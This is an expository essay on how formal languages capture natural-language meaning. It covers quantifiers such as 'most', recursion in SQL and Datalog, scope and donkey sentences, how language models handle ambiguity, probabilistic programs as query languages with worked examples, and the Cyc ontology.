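### "Most", "connected to" and "one another"

First-order logic has two quantifiers, ∃ and ∀, which means "everything". With → for "if … then", "every patient recovered" becomes ∀x (Patient(x) → Recovered(x)). "Most patients recovered" means that more patients recovered than didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) defines it for any two sets A and B:

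most(A, B) is true if |A ∩ B| > |A − B|

Here A is the set of patients and B the set of people who recovered. A ∩ B contains the patients who recovered, A − B contains those who didn't, and the vertical bars give the size of a set.

First-order logic cannot express "most" because a formula with k quantifiers can refer to at most k things at a time. Suppose k patients recovered and k did not in one hospital, while k + 1 recovered and k did not in another. "Most patients recovered" is false in the first hospital and true in the second. To tell them apart, a formula must pick out k + 1 different patients who recovered, which takes more than k quantifiers. A formula with more quantifiers can separate these two hospitals but fails on larger ones.

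Boolos (1984) points out in *To Be is to be a Value of a Variable* that "For every A there is a B" looks like a sentence of first-order logic but means that there are at least as many Bs as As. A parser that translates "For every patient there is a bed" word by word gets ∀x (Patient(x) → ∃y Bed(y)), which is true of a hospital with 300 patients and one bed.

SQL solves this with COUNT. Here is the query for "Did most patients who took drug A have a reaction?":

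```sql
SELECT
  (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Took
   WHERE patient IN (SELECT patient FROM Had))
  >
  (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Took
   WHERE patient NOT IN (SELECT patient FROM Had));
```

On the hospital's records it compares 2 (Ana and Ben) with 1 (Carla) and returns "true".

Being able to count does not let a query language express some questions about connections, such as whether any route links two cities. Libkin's *Expressive Power of SQL* gives the example of a table of direct flights. One join finds the pairs of cities with a single stop between them, and another finds the pairs with two stops, but no fixed number of joins finds every pair with a route between them. This is because whether a first-order query returns a pair of cities depends only on the pattern of flights within a fixed distance of them. Suppose a long line of cities has flights in one direction only, and cities a and b are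 far from each other and from both ends. You can fly from a to b but not from b to a. The flights near a look the same as the flights near b, so the query returns both (a, b) and (b, a) or neither.

The usual solution is recursion, a rule that refers to itself. In Datalog, a query language made of such rules, two lines are enough:

```
reach(x, y) :- flight(x, y).
reach(x, y) :- reach(x, z), flight(z, y).
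```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". The system applies the rules until they produce no new pairs. A hospital could use the same two rules to find every ward that a bad batch of drug A might have reached. SQL has a similar construct, WITH RECURSIVE. According to *GQL and SQL/PGQ* (Gheerbrant, Libkin and colleagues, 2024), its designers adopted it because of proofs that first-order logic cannot express reachability.

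Those proofs did not fully answer the question for SQL, which can express more than first-order logic because it can count. Libkin shows that SQL still can't express reachability, even with counting and arithmetic, as long as queries can only test whether two names are equal. If queries can also put names in alphabetical order, proving that they can't express reachability would have solved old open problems in complexity theory.

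New languages have similar gaps. Gheerbrant and colleagues studied two recent international standards for querying networks, such as bank accounts linked by transfers. Both make it easy to find a chain of transfers along which the account balances rise, but their pattern matching has no natural way to require that each transfer be later than the one before. A common workaround timed out even on tiny networks. Recursive SQL can handle this query by storing the time of the last transfer with each chain.

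Plural words can take a sentence beyond first-order logic too. The best-known example is the Geach-Kaplan sentence, "Some critics admire only one another". Boolos takes it to mean that there is a collection of critics, none of whom admires himself or anyone outside the collection. If we talk only about critics and write A(x,y) for "x admires y", this becomes

∃X (∃x X(x) ∧ ∀x∀y (X(x) ∧ A(x,y) → x ≠ y ∧ X(y)))

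The capital X stands for a collection instead of a single critic, which makes this a formula of second-order logic.

The philosopher David Kaplan proved that no first-order formula has the same meaning as "Some critics admire only one another." He replaced the critics with numbers, letting 0 admire every number and every other number admire only the one before it. Any collection of ordinary whole numbers has a smallest member. If that member is 0, it admires itself, and otherwise it admires a number outside the collection, so the sentence is false. Non-standard number systems satisfy exactly the same first-order formulas but contain extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. These extra numbers have no smallest member and admire only one another, so the sentence is true in those systems. A first-order translation would have to be true in both kinds of system or false in both.

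SQL can nevertheless express this question. The sentence is true exactly when there is a critic who doesn't admire himself and from whom no chain of admiration leads to anyone who does. That critic and everyone on the chains that start from him form the collection. Recursion finds the chains, and NOT EXISTS rules out the self-admirers. Boolos was not always sure that the sentence about critics was good English, and was happier with "Some computers communicate only with one another", which a network administrator might want to know.

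This trick doesn't work for second-order logic in general. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether it can divide its staff into three teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they have quarrelled with. This is also a question about collections, but every known method takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

### Beliefs, generics, modals and groups

For the sentences in this table, a suitable logic exists. The trouble starts when a parser forces them into simple predicates:

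| Sentence | Naive translation | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agency thinks drug A is safe | ThinksSafe(agency, drugA) | The agency thinks that the drug that gave Ben a seizure is safe |
| Ravens are black | ∀x (Raven(x) → Black(x)) | An albino raven is black |
| Carla can take drug A, and she can take drug B | CanTake(carla, drugA) ∧ CanTake(carla, drugB) | Carla can take both drugs together |
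| The engineers built the bridge | ∀x (Engineer(x) → Built(x, bridge)) | Each engineer built the bridge |

**Beliefs.** The conclusion about the agency follows if drug A did give Ben a seizure, because a first-order predicate applies to a thing whatever we call it. But the agency may never have heard of Ben. The standard fix is to say that the agency thinks that p if p is true in every possible world compatible with its beliefs. In some of those worlds Ben's seizure had another cause, so the bad conclusion no longer follows. But on this account the agency also believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, including theorems nobody has proved yet.

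Coppola instead lets a whole statement be the argument of a predicate, which would give something like thinks(agency, safe(drugA)). This avoids unlimited belief, but somebody has to write rules for what follows from a belief. Without them, the system can't even infer "the agency thinks drug A is safe" from "the agency thinks drug A is safe and cheap".

**Generics.** A generic is a general statement that tolerates exceptions. "Ravens are black" can be read as "most ravens are black", but "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though most mosquitoes do not carry it. Similarly, "Drug A causes seizures" may be true even if the drug affects only one patient in a thousand. If the parser translates this sentence with ∀ ("for all"), it is true only if every patient who took the drug had a seizure, whereas with ∃ ("there exists") it is true even if a single patient had one by coincidence.

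One fix is a default rule, such as "ravens are black unless the records say otherwise", though a new record can then overturn an old conclusion. Another is to weight each rule. Coppola's system gives "always" a weight of 0.99, "usually" 0.9 and "sometimes" 0.5, and its grammar turns "A sparrow is a bird" into an "always" rule. An "always" rule is fine for sparrows but would be absurd for drug A and seizures. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) models the probability that a generic is true as rising with the underlying conditional probability, which is closer to the probabilistic programs of the next section.

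**Modals** are words such as "can", "may" and "should". The mistake about Carla is the most dangerous one in the table, because a query that joins the two CanTake facts runs without an error and may lead someone to give her a harmful combination. In modal logic, ◇ means "it is possible that", and ◇p ∧ ◇q does not imply ◇(p ∧ q). But someone must specify what counts as possible, such as what is safe for Carla or what the hospital's rules permit. The database also needs information about combinations, and 20 drugs have more than a million of them, though a table of dangerous pairs would probably cover most of what doctors need.

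"Can" may also mean that someone is able to ensure a result. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) translates sentences such as "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" into ATL, a logic with an operator for what an agent can ensure regardless of what the other agents do.

**Groups.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* notes that logic students learn to rewrite "Alice and Bob are hungry" as "Alice is hungry and Bob is hungry". The logician Gottlob Frege saw that this fails for "Siemens and Halske have built the first major telegraph network", and he suggested that the two names together designate a compound object. A database can do much the same by giving the group its own ID and listing its members in a separate table. Someone then has to decide for each verb whether what is true of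 the group is also true of each member. This holds for "are hungry" but not for "built the bridge", and "lifted the patient" can be read either way. If a clerk records "Drugs A and B caused the seizure" as two separate causes, a drug safety officer may withdraw two drugs that are harmful only when taken together.

Coppola argues that natural language needs only three levels of logic (quantifiers over things, statements as arguments, and variables for predicates) and that "the remaining work is lexical, not logical". That seems roughly right for the sentences in the table, but the lexical work includes nearly everything that makes them difficult. The evidence is also thin. The system passed all 44 of its reasoning tests, but each kind of reasoning had only one to three tests, and none covered the third level.

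### One sentence, several formulas

"Every reviewer read a report" has two translations:

- Possibly different reports: ∀x (Reviewer(x) → ∃y (Report(y) ∧ Read(x,y)))
- The same report: ∃y (Report(y) ∧ ∀x (Reviewer(x) → Read(x,y)))

If Eva read only the budget report and Finn read only the safety report, the first formula is true and the second is false. The formulas differ in the scope of each quantifier, which is the part of the formula it governs. A grammar can produce both formulas by applying the two quantifiers in different orders, as *Quantifiers, Anaphora, and Intensionality* shows for "Every candidate appointed a manager". Three quantifiers can be applied in up to six orders, though some may give the same meaning.

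The choice of scope affects the rovers' safety. The designers presumably want every rover to be able to avoid all hazardous areas. On the other reading, there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid. A verifier could prove that version even for rovers that are certain to drive into another hazardous area.

People usually settle scope with common sense. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) describes a language model that took "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" to be about a single state, and concludes that such inferences are beyond statistical models. That conclusion was too sweeping even then, since a few failures by one model can't show that all such models must fail.

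Pronouns cause a different difficulty in "Every farmer who owns a donkey feeds it", the standard example of a donkey sentence. If a parser translates "a donkey" with ∃ where it stands, it gets

∀x (Farmer(x) ∧ ∃y (Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x,y)) → Feeds(x,y))

The last y, which translates "it", is outside the scope of ∃y, so it doesn't refer to the donkey and the formula is neither true nor false. First-order logic has two good translations, which *Generalized Quantifiers on Dependent Types* (2014) calls the strong and the weak reading:

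- Strong (he feeds every donkey he owns): ∀x∀y (Farmer(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x,y) → Feeds(x,y))
- Weak (he feeds at least one): ∀x (Farmer(x) ∧ ∃y (Donkey(y) ∧ Owns(x,y)) → ∃z (Donkey(z) ∧ Owns(x,z) ∧ Feeds(x,z)))

On the strong reading of "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", John beats every donkey he owns, so "a" becomes ∀ instead of its usual ∃. A parser that builds meanings word by word therefore needs a special rule. One solution, dynamic semantics, lets "a donkey" introduce something that later pronouns can refer to, but this makes the theory of sentence meaning more complicated. The theory also needs rules for when later pronouns can't refer back. After "John owns a donkey, and he beats it", the next sentence can refer to the donkey as "it", but this doesn't work after the "if" sentence. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) uses such pairs to test language models.

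Donkey sentences can be ordinary questions, such as "Did every patient who had a reaction report it?" If a patient had a rash and a seizure but reported only the rash, the answer is no on the strong reading, which requires patients to report every reaction, and yes on the weak reading, which requires them to report at least one.

With "most", the strong translation can also lead to a counting error. Suppose ten farmers own one donkey each and don't feed it, while an eleventh owns twenty and feeds them all. "Most farmers who own a donkey feed it" is false, because only 1 farmer in 11 does. But a query that joins farmers to donkeys and counts the rows returns true, because 20 of the 30 donkeys are fed. The parser that counted reactions instead of patients made the same mistake.

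### How language models handle scope

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) tested seven models with short stories that each favoured one reading of a sentence, and measured the probability each model gave the sentence after each story. For "Every child climbed a tree", most models gave a higher probability after the story in which each child climbs a different tree, which is also the reading people prefer. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which one child climbs them all, but the models mostly gave a higher probability after the story with different children. The models therefore tended to give "every" scope over "a" regardless of word order. The newest of these models dates from 2023 and the largest has 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for current systems.

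*Probing Ambiguity* tested a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 440 questions from AMBROSIA, 131 of them ambiguous in scope or in other ways. Given the schema and a prompt asking for several queries, the model covered every valid reading for 52% of the questions. A two-agent method raised this to 70%. One agent proposes a reading, and the other has to find a different one. The system then runs both queries and keeps them only if their results differ.

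That last step spares the user pointless questions, but it can hide an ambiguity. If every reviewer has read the safety report, both readings of the reviewer sentence return "true", and the system drops one. The answer is correct today, but if someone saves the query and runs it again next month, it may be wrong because the data may have changed and the system may have kept the reading the user didn't intend.

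Models also tend not to ask for clarification. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had up to ten turns with a simulated user, but nobody told them that the requests were ambiguous. They usually tried to answer at once, often on a wrong assumption. The tests covered many kinds of ambiguity, so they don't show whether scope ambiguity is especially hard for these models.

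### The price of a richer language

A more expressive language could avoid these limits, but the more a language can express, the harder it generally is for a computer to draw conclusions in it. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman, two researchers in knowledge representation, described this tradeoff in the 1980s. Their best-known example is a small language for defining concepts, in which the computer has to decide whether everything that fits one definition must also fit another. With definitions like "a person all of whose friends are doctors", the time this takes grows at most with the square of their length. Levesque and Brachman then added definitions that restrict the relation itself, like "a person all of whose female friends are doctors". With that one addition, no known method is efficient in every case.

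The trade-off matters more for reasoning than for looking things up. If a database lists all the facts, a computer can check any first-order query against the rows and will always finish. But if the records can also include entries like "Ben or Dev had a seizure", the computer may have to consider both cases, and 20 such entries can produce more than a million combinations.

Coppola keeps reasoning fast by leaving out rules that need case-by-case analysis, including proof by cases. Suppose the ward needs an inspection if Ben had a seizure, and also if Dev had one. A person who learns that one of them did, but not which, can use proof by cases to conclude that the ward needs an inspection.

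Some languages are so expressive that no program, however long it runs, can list every formula that is true under all interpretations. Full second-order logic is one of them, whereas a program can in principle do this for first-order logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by the logician Per Lindström which shows that any logic of a broad class that is stronger than first-order logic must lack either such a program or another basic property of first-order logic.

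A good reply is that most users don't need an expressive language. If the officer asks the same twenty questions every month, the hospital needs only a language and schema that cover them. A table with columns for agency, drug and verdict is enough to answer "Which agencies think drug A is safe?", even though it is the naive translation of a belief report. The bad conclusion about Ben appears only when a query combines that table with his medical records.

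This reply works as long as the questions stay fixed, but a text-to-SQL system lets users ask new ones. Its parser may answer "Does the agency think that the drug that gave Ben a seizure is safe?" by joining the two tables and returning "yes". A system with a narrow language therefore has to recognise and refuse questions that it can't express. Free text has an advantage when nobody can predict what users will ask, since the Scientist AI would accept a sentence about an agency's beliefs without anyone adding a table for it.

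## Probabilistic programs as the query language

A probabilistic program can express a generic statement such as "Bad batches of drug A cause seizures" as a higher probability of seizures. The program is ordinary code that makes random draws, so each run produces one possible world. Adding conditioning and querying turns it into a query language. Conditioning on evidence keeps only the worlds that agree with an observation, and querying an expression finds its value in those worlds.

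*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two random variables, X and Y. If both are fair coins, there are four possible worlds, each with a probability of 0.25. Observing that Y is true removes two worlds and raises the probability of the other two to 0.5 each. "X or Y" is true in both, so its probability rises from 0.75 to 1. A probabilistic database is a very simple program of this kind, with one independent draw for each row.

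### A tug-of-war tournament

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, propose that a language model should translate sentences into such code and leave the reasoning to the program. They call this rational meaning construction. Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament, which they describe in Church, a language that puts the name of each function before its inputs:

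```scheme
(define strength (mem (lambda (player) (gaussian 50 20))))
(define laziness (mem (lambda (player) (uniform 0 1))))

(define (team-strength team)
  (sum (map (lambda (player)
              (if (flip (laziness player))
                  (/ (strength player) 2)
                  (strength player)))
            team)))

(define (won-against a b)
  (> (team-strength a) (team-strength b)))
```

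The first line draws each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The function `mem` stores the draw, so a player keeps the same strength throughout one world. Laziness is the probability that a player pulls with half strength in a given match. The team with the larger total pull wins.

Now a friend reports that Josh beat Lio, then beat Alex, and that even together Lio and Alex could not beat him. Would a newcomer called Gabe beat Josh? The three facts become conditions and the question becomes a query:

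```scheme
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

The translator was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Its prompt contained the tug-of-war program and a few example translations, and the user marked each sentence as a fact or a question.

Church can answer the query by rejection sampling:

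1. Draw a strength and a laziness for every player.
2. Play the three matches, and discard the world if any result differs from the friend's report.
3. Otherwise, play Gabe against Josh and record who wins.
4. Repeat until there are 1,000 worlds left. The answer is the share in which Gabe won.

Suppose that in one world Josh has a strength of 68, Lio 45, Alex 52 and Gabe 60. If Josh pulls with full strength, he wins the first two matches. In the third, Lio and Alex have a combined strength of 97, so Josh loses if they both try, and the program discards the world. If both are lazy, they pull with only 48.5, so Josh wins and the program keeps the world. If Josh is then lazy against Gabe, he pulls with 34 and loses unless Gabe is lazy too.

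Before any evidence, Gabe's chance is 50%, because the model treats all players alike. With the three conditions, Wong and colleagues get 23.9%. An estimate from 1,000 worlds has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the digit after the decimal point is not reliable.

Then Gabe beats Josh after all. Gabe may be very strong, or Josh may have been lazy that day. The program lowers its estimate of Gabe's strength if the friend adds that Josh tends to slack off, and raises it if the friend says that Josh is rarely lazy. These updates follow from the few lines that define strength, laziness and winning, without anyone writing a separate rule for them.

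### What this adds to SQL, and what it costs

Suppose Ben and Carla took drug A from the same batch. A short program can represent the connection between their seizures that a database of independent rows leaves out:

```scheme
(define bad-batch (flip 0.1))
(define seizure
  (mem (lambda (patient) (flip (if bad-batch 0.5 0.01)))))
(condition (seizure 'ben))
(query (seizure 'carla))
```

Without the condition that Ben had a seizure, Carla's risk is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 6%. Ben's seizure raises the probability of a bad batch from 10% to 85%, and Carla's risk to about 43%. An ordinary SQL query can report only that the hospital has no record of a seizure for her.

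A program can also reason about people and events that nobody recorded. Wong and colleagues give the example of a family in which Blake is Avery's sister and Charlie is their father and Dana's grandfather. A database can store the last fact as a row in a table of grandfathers, but the row doesn't identify Dana's parent. Their program generates whole family trees and discards those that contradict the facts. In every remaining tree, Dana's parent is Avery, Blake or another child of Charlie's whom nobody mentioned. A listener who hears that Blake has two children might lean towards Blake, but learning that Dana is an only child rules Blake out.

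The drawback is that the program's assumptions become part of the question. In the drug example, the result depends heavily on the 0.1 in the first line. If only 1% of batches are bad, the same query gives Carla a 17% risk after Ben's seizure instead of 43%.

The program's structure matters too. The tug-of-war model adds up the strengths of a team, so Josh's win against two people is impressive. If it averaged them, beating Lio and Alex together would count for little more than beating either of them alone. Some assumptions are wrong. The bell curve gives about six players in 1,000 a negative strength, and because laziness halves strength, it makes these players pull harder, turning −10 into −5. This hardly affects the tournament, but it shows how easily a model can include something its writer never intended.

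The translation also turns vague words into numbers. One example in the prompt translates "very strong" as a strength above 75, which only 11% of players have. Codex chose 60 for "pretty strong" (the top 31%) and a laziness above 0.9 for "real slackers". Wong and colleagues admit that such thresholds are arbitrary. Anyone who can read the code can see and change them, but the officer would have to check a model of the world as well as a query.

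### When a language model writes the world model

Somebody also has to write that model, and a program about tug-of-war is useless for questions about canoes. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, write a new one for each situation. Their Model Synthesis Architecture starts from a short description of a sporting event, some results and some questions:

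1. Llama translates the results and questions into code. The code may use functions that don't exist yet, such as `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`.
2. Llama writes eight descriptions of the relevant background in English, each with a list of which variables depend on which. One might say that stronger athletes tend to try harder. Llama then scores the descriptions, and the system keeps the best.
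3. Llama turns that description into a probabilistic program that defines the missing functions. The system accepts the first program that runs and returns answers.
4. Rejection sampling produces a distribution over answers to each question.

Because the aim was to reproduce human judgment, the researchers asked people the same questions. In the first experiment, 78 participants read detailed explanations of tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the second, 80 participants read only brief descriptions and had to fill in the missing details. In the third, 20 participants read scenarios with an extra comment from someone else, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink. Each scenario had eight questions about the athletes and future matches, and participants gave five guesses per question to show how unsure they were.

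The programs' answers matched people's answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other. Llama on its own usually fitted less well, even when it reasoned step by step, although it did about as well as the programs on biathlon. The gap was widest in the third experiment. Llama tended to give surprising results too much weight, and a single loss could make it rate a consistently fast athlete below a slow one. A later paper, *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), reports an R² of 0.769 for the programs on sports scenarios, so their average answers account for about 77% of the variation in people's average answers.

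This is good evidence that the programs' inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that they are correct. The athletes are imaginary, so there is no true strength to check the answers against, and people can all make the same mistake. The comparison also used only a language model from 2024. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better on their own but also to write better programs, so it isn't clear how the gap would change.

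Some of the programs contain odd assumptions. When one participant commented that Quinn was new to canoe racing, Llama defined an inexperienced racer as someone with both low strength and low effort, so the program could not represent a strong, hard-working beginner. In another program, an energy drink makes an athlete 30% stronger, a number with no basis in the scenario. Llama also often failed to express that an injury affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied functions for reasoning about time. The only test of a finished program was whether it ran, and a program with a false assumption can pass that test, as can a text-to-SQL query with a missing join.

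### Weighting models by the data

If there are enough observations, a system can test its models against them. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, asks a language model for many formal models of the same problem, computes an answer from each and gives more weight to the models that predicted the data well:

p(z | x, t) = Σ p(m | x, t) × p(z | x, m), summed over all models m

p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) × p(x | m)

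- t is the user's description of the problem, x is the data, and z is what the user wants to know.
- p(m | t) is the probability that the language model writes model m for this description.
- p(x | m) is the probability that m gave to the data before seeing them, known as the marginal likelihood.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The weights have to add up to 1.

The first line has the same form as the average over candidate parses, except that the weights also depend on the data. There are too many possible models to enumerate, so Domke samples them from the language model. Models that are more probable under the language model appear more often in the sample, which already accounts for p(m | t), so each sampled model needs only a weight proportional to p(x | m).

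In one of his examples, a user has recorded 22 days of weather, with 1 for rain, and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow:

1100000111000000000111

It rained on only 8 of the 22 days, which suggests a dry day. But the weather usually stays the same from one day to the next, and the last three days were wet. (It stayed the same 17 times out of 21. Domke writes 14, which seems to be a slip.)

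Two simple models show how the weighting works. The first treats the days as independent, with an unknown chance of rain. The second gives the first day an even chance of rain, and each later day an unknown chance of having the same weather as the day before. Both start by treating every value of the unknown chance as equally likely.

| Model | Chance of rain tomorrow | Probability of the data |
|---|---|---|
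| Independent days | 0.375 | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Weather tends to persist | 0.783 | 1 in 263,000 |

A plain average of the two predictions is 0.58. The data are 28 times as probable under the second model as under the first, so if the language model writes both models equally often, the weighted average is 0.77.

Domke's own results look similar. Llama-3.3-70B wrote 1,024 models, of which 960 ran. Their plain average was 0.573 and their weighted average was 0.793, with most of the weight on a single model that allowed for patterns over several days.

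Weighting models this way improves on counting how many samples agree, because a popular but bad model loses its influence. But it can be wasteful. For a problem about the density of gold along a rod, Domke generated 16,384 models, of which only 192 ran on the smaller dataset and 71 on the larger. Nearly all the weight went to three models on the smaller dataset and one on the larger. On two other problems, about opinion polls and city temperatures, weighting gave no obvious improvement over a plain average. Weighting also can't correct a false assumption that every model shares.

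Garg and colleagues get varied programs from a single one written by a language model by treating some of its digits and operators as random, using the probabilities the language model gave to the alternatives. This raised accuracy by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and coding without any extra calls to the language model. But changing a digit or a plus sign would not turn a weather model that treats days as independent into one where the weather persists from day to day, so Domke's method would still need the language model to write many separate programs.

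*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) extends model weighing to simulators. A language model writes several candidate simulators, and the system discards any that crash or return infinite values. Given the data, neural networks then estimate how probable each remaining simulator is and what its settings should be.

Data can show which model describes the world better, but not what the user meant. Domke largely avoids this problem by having the user declare the quantity to predict, such as rain the next day, and requiring every model to include it. But in the officer's case, the models might differ over what counts as a "serious" reaction. Weighting them by the hospital's records would then favour whichever definition made the records easiest to predict, which may not be the one she meant.

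### A world model made of logic

*Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding* (Saparov and Mitchell, 2021) describes an earlier system, the Probabilistic Worldbuilding Model, that uses no language models. Its world model is a theory, meaning a set of axioms in higher-order logic, where variables can also stand for predicates. The system translates each sentence it reads into a logical form, then infers axioms from which all the sentences so far follow. Simpler theories have a higher prior probability. When the parser reads the next sentence, it can favor interpretations that fit the current theory.

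People can read every part of this, but the grammar took a lot of manual work. Saparov and Mitchell wrote the rules of English syntax by hand and trained the parser on 55 labelled sentences and a short list of words. They then tested the system on 5,270 questions about birds and electrical circuits from a dataset called ProofWriter, none of which it had seen in training:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
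| Worldbuilding model, intuitionistic logic | 100% |
| Worldbuilding model, classical logic | 93.43% |
| Better of two neural systems | 98.82% |

Classical logic accepts "A or not A" for every statement A, but intuitionistic logic does not. The same question can therefore have different answers depending on the logic, so users need to know which logic the question assumes to get the answers they expect.

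Another assumption is that no two things share a name. Without it, "Bill is a bird" and "Bill is not a bird" could both be true if there were two Bills. Saparov and Mitchell therefore made a theory less probable by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰ if it contained two things with the same name. That was fine for ProofWriter, but a hospital system with the same prior would treat two patients called Ben as one person.

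The perfect score is impressive for 2021, but ProofWriter's sentences come from templates, which makes them easy to parse. The system also beat its competitors on more natural texts about fictional geography. But a hand-written grammar covers far less English than a language model can translate, and the later systems gave up some of this transparency to get that coverage.

### Training on the programs' answers

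Running a new program for every question can be slow, especially when the evidence is improbable and rejection sampling discards nearly every world. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the programs only for training. A language model generated 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, and 59,633 questions about them. It also wrote a probabilistic program for each scenario. The researchers ran the programs and trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, to reproduce the resulting distributions.

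After training, Llama's R² with human judgments on sports scenarios rose from 0.509 to 0.775, about the same as the programs' R² in the 2025 study. A version trained only on sports also came closer to the programs' answers on healthcare. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama's calibration error fell from 28 to 11 percentage points, while its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. The model mainly learned how uncertain to be, since training on the whole distribution worked better than training on its average.

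The comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is less convincing. Gemini is a much stronger model, yet it matched the programs' answers less closely than even the untrained Llama. But those answers are correct only under the programs' own assumptions, so Gemini would lose points if it made different but equally reasonable guesses about how much athletes vary.

The trained model answers free-text questions without writing a program, much as the Scientist AI's Predictor would estimate a posterior directly. The officer would no longer have to wait for a simulation, but she couldn't look up what chance of a bad batch the answer assumed.

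## Building the vocabulary by hand: Cyc and other large ontologies

A formal query can use only predicates that someone has defined. Suppose a new doctor records Ben's reaction as a "tonic-clonic seizure". The officer's query now returns "false", because the Serious table lists only "seizure" and nothing in the database connects the two terms. An ontology supplies such connections. It is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations, linked by axioms such as "every tonic-clonic seizure is a seizure".

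The most ambitious attempt to write an ontology by hand is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 and later continued at his company, Cycorp. While a hospital's schema has to cover only the hospital's records, Lenat wanted Cyc to have a vocabulary for everything people talk about and to contain the common sense they take for granted.

### What Cyc set out to do

Each AI program of the early 1980s covered one narrow subject, so a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. Lenat expected that once people had entered enough common sense by hand, Cyc could learn the rest by reading. The first plan was to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993, with about 150 person-years of work. The team later decided to encode what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows it.

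Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cycorp's staff found this knowledge. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense, such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. If we replace "head" with "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would write "horses have heads" as an axiom and generalise it as far as it stayed true by default, perhaps to "animals have heads". They would also add axioms that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse.

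A general rule can save a lot of typing. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 kinds of living thing, and Cyc must be able to infer that nearly all of these pairs have no members in common. The staff gave Cyc the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

Even so, the work took far longer than planned. Lenat and Marcus put it at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Yuxi Liu's history of Cyc, which Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. These figures are consistent, since 50 people working for 40 years make 2,000 person-years, which cost $200 million at $100,000 per person-year. That works out to about $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion. Around 1990, the team estimated 80 minutes per rule, so many of the 30 million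 assertions are probably simple facts or variations on a pattern rather than axioms that people wrote and checked one at a time.

### CycL and microtheories

Cyc's language, CycL, includes all of first-order logic and also allows statements about other statements, so it can express what one person believes that another person wants. An assertion begins with its predicate:

```
(#$genls #$TonicClonicSeizure #$Seizure)
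```

The predicate `genls` means that everything in the first collection is also in the second, and `#$` marks a name in Cyc's vocabulary. Suppose another assertion places seizures among serious reactions. The officer can then ask which patients took drug A and had a serious reaction (the medical names in these examples are invented):

```
(#$and
  (#$took ?PATIENT #$DrugA)
  (#$had ?PATIENT ?REACTION)
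  (#$isa ?REACTION #$SeriousReaction))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and `isa` means that an individual belongs to a collection. Cyc looks for values that make all three conditions true. It can follow the two `genls` links from Ben's tonic-clonic seizure to serious reactions, so it returns Ben, along with each step of the reasoning and the source of each fact.

Cyc contains millions of assertions on many subjects, and some are bound to contradict each other. Cyc handles the contradictions by dividing its assertions into microtheories, which are named contexts with their own assumptions. It can list several Jedi in the StarWars context, but in the RealWorld context it answers that there are none. If two drug agencies disagree about whether a night in hospital makes a reaction serious, each agency's definition of "serious" can have its own microtheory. A microtheory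 can also hold a group's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

Microtheories also keep assertions short, because assertions in a microtheory for 2023 don't each have to include the year. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories, and a narrow one can inherit from broader ones. For example, the one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for hockey and Canadian sports.

However, the context is another part of the query that can be wrong. If the officer runs her query in the other agency's microtheory, she gets that agency's definition of "serious" and no error message. Even a trained ontologist could easily need several minutes to find the right context in the version of Cyc that Cycorp released to researchers.

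### From one theorem prover to 1,100 modules

The point of all these axioms is to answer questions whose answers nobody has entered. In Lenat and Marcus's main example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs rules such as these:

- People love their children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
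- People smile when something makes them happy.

A theorem prover starts by assuming that the person is *not* smiling. It then combines the rules and facts two at a time. For example, "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children" together give "people love their daughters". After several more steps it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers yes.

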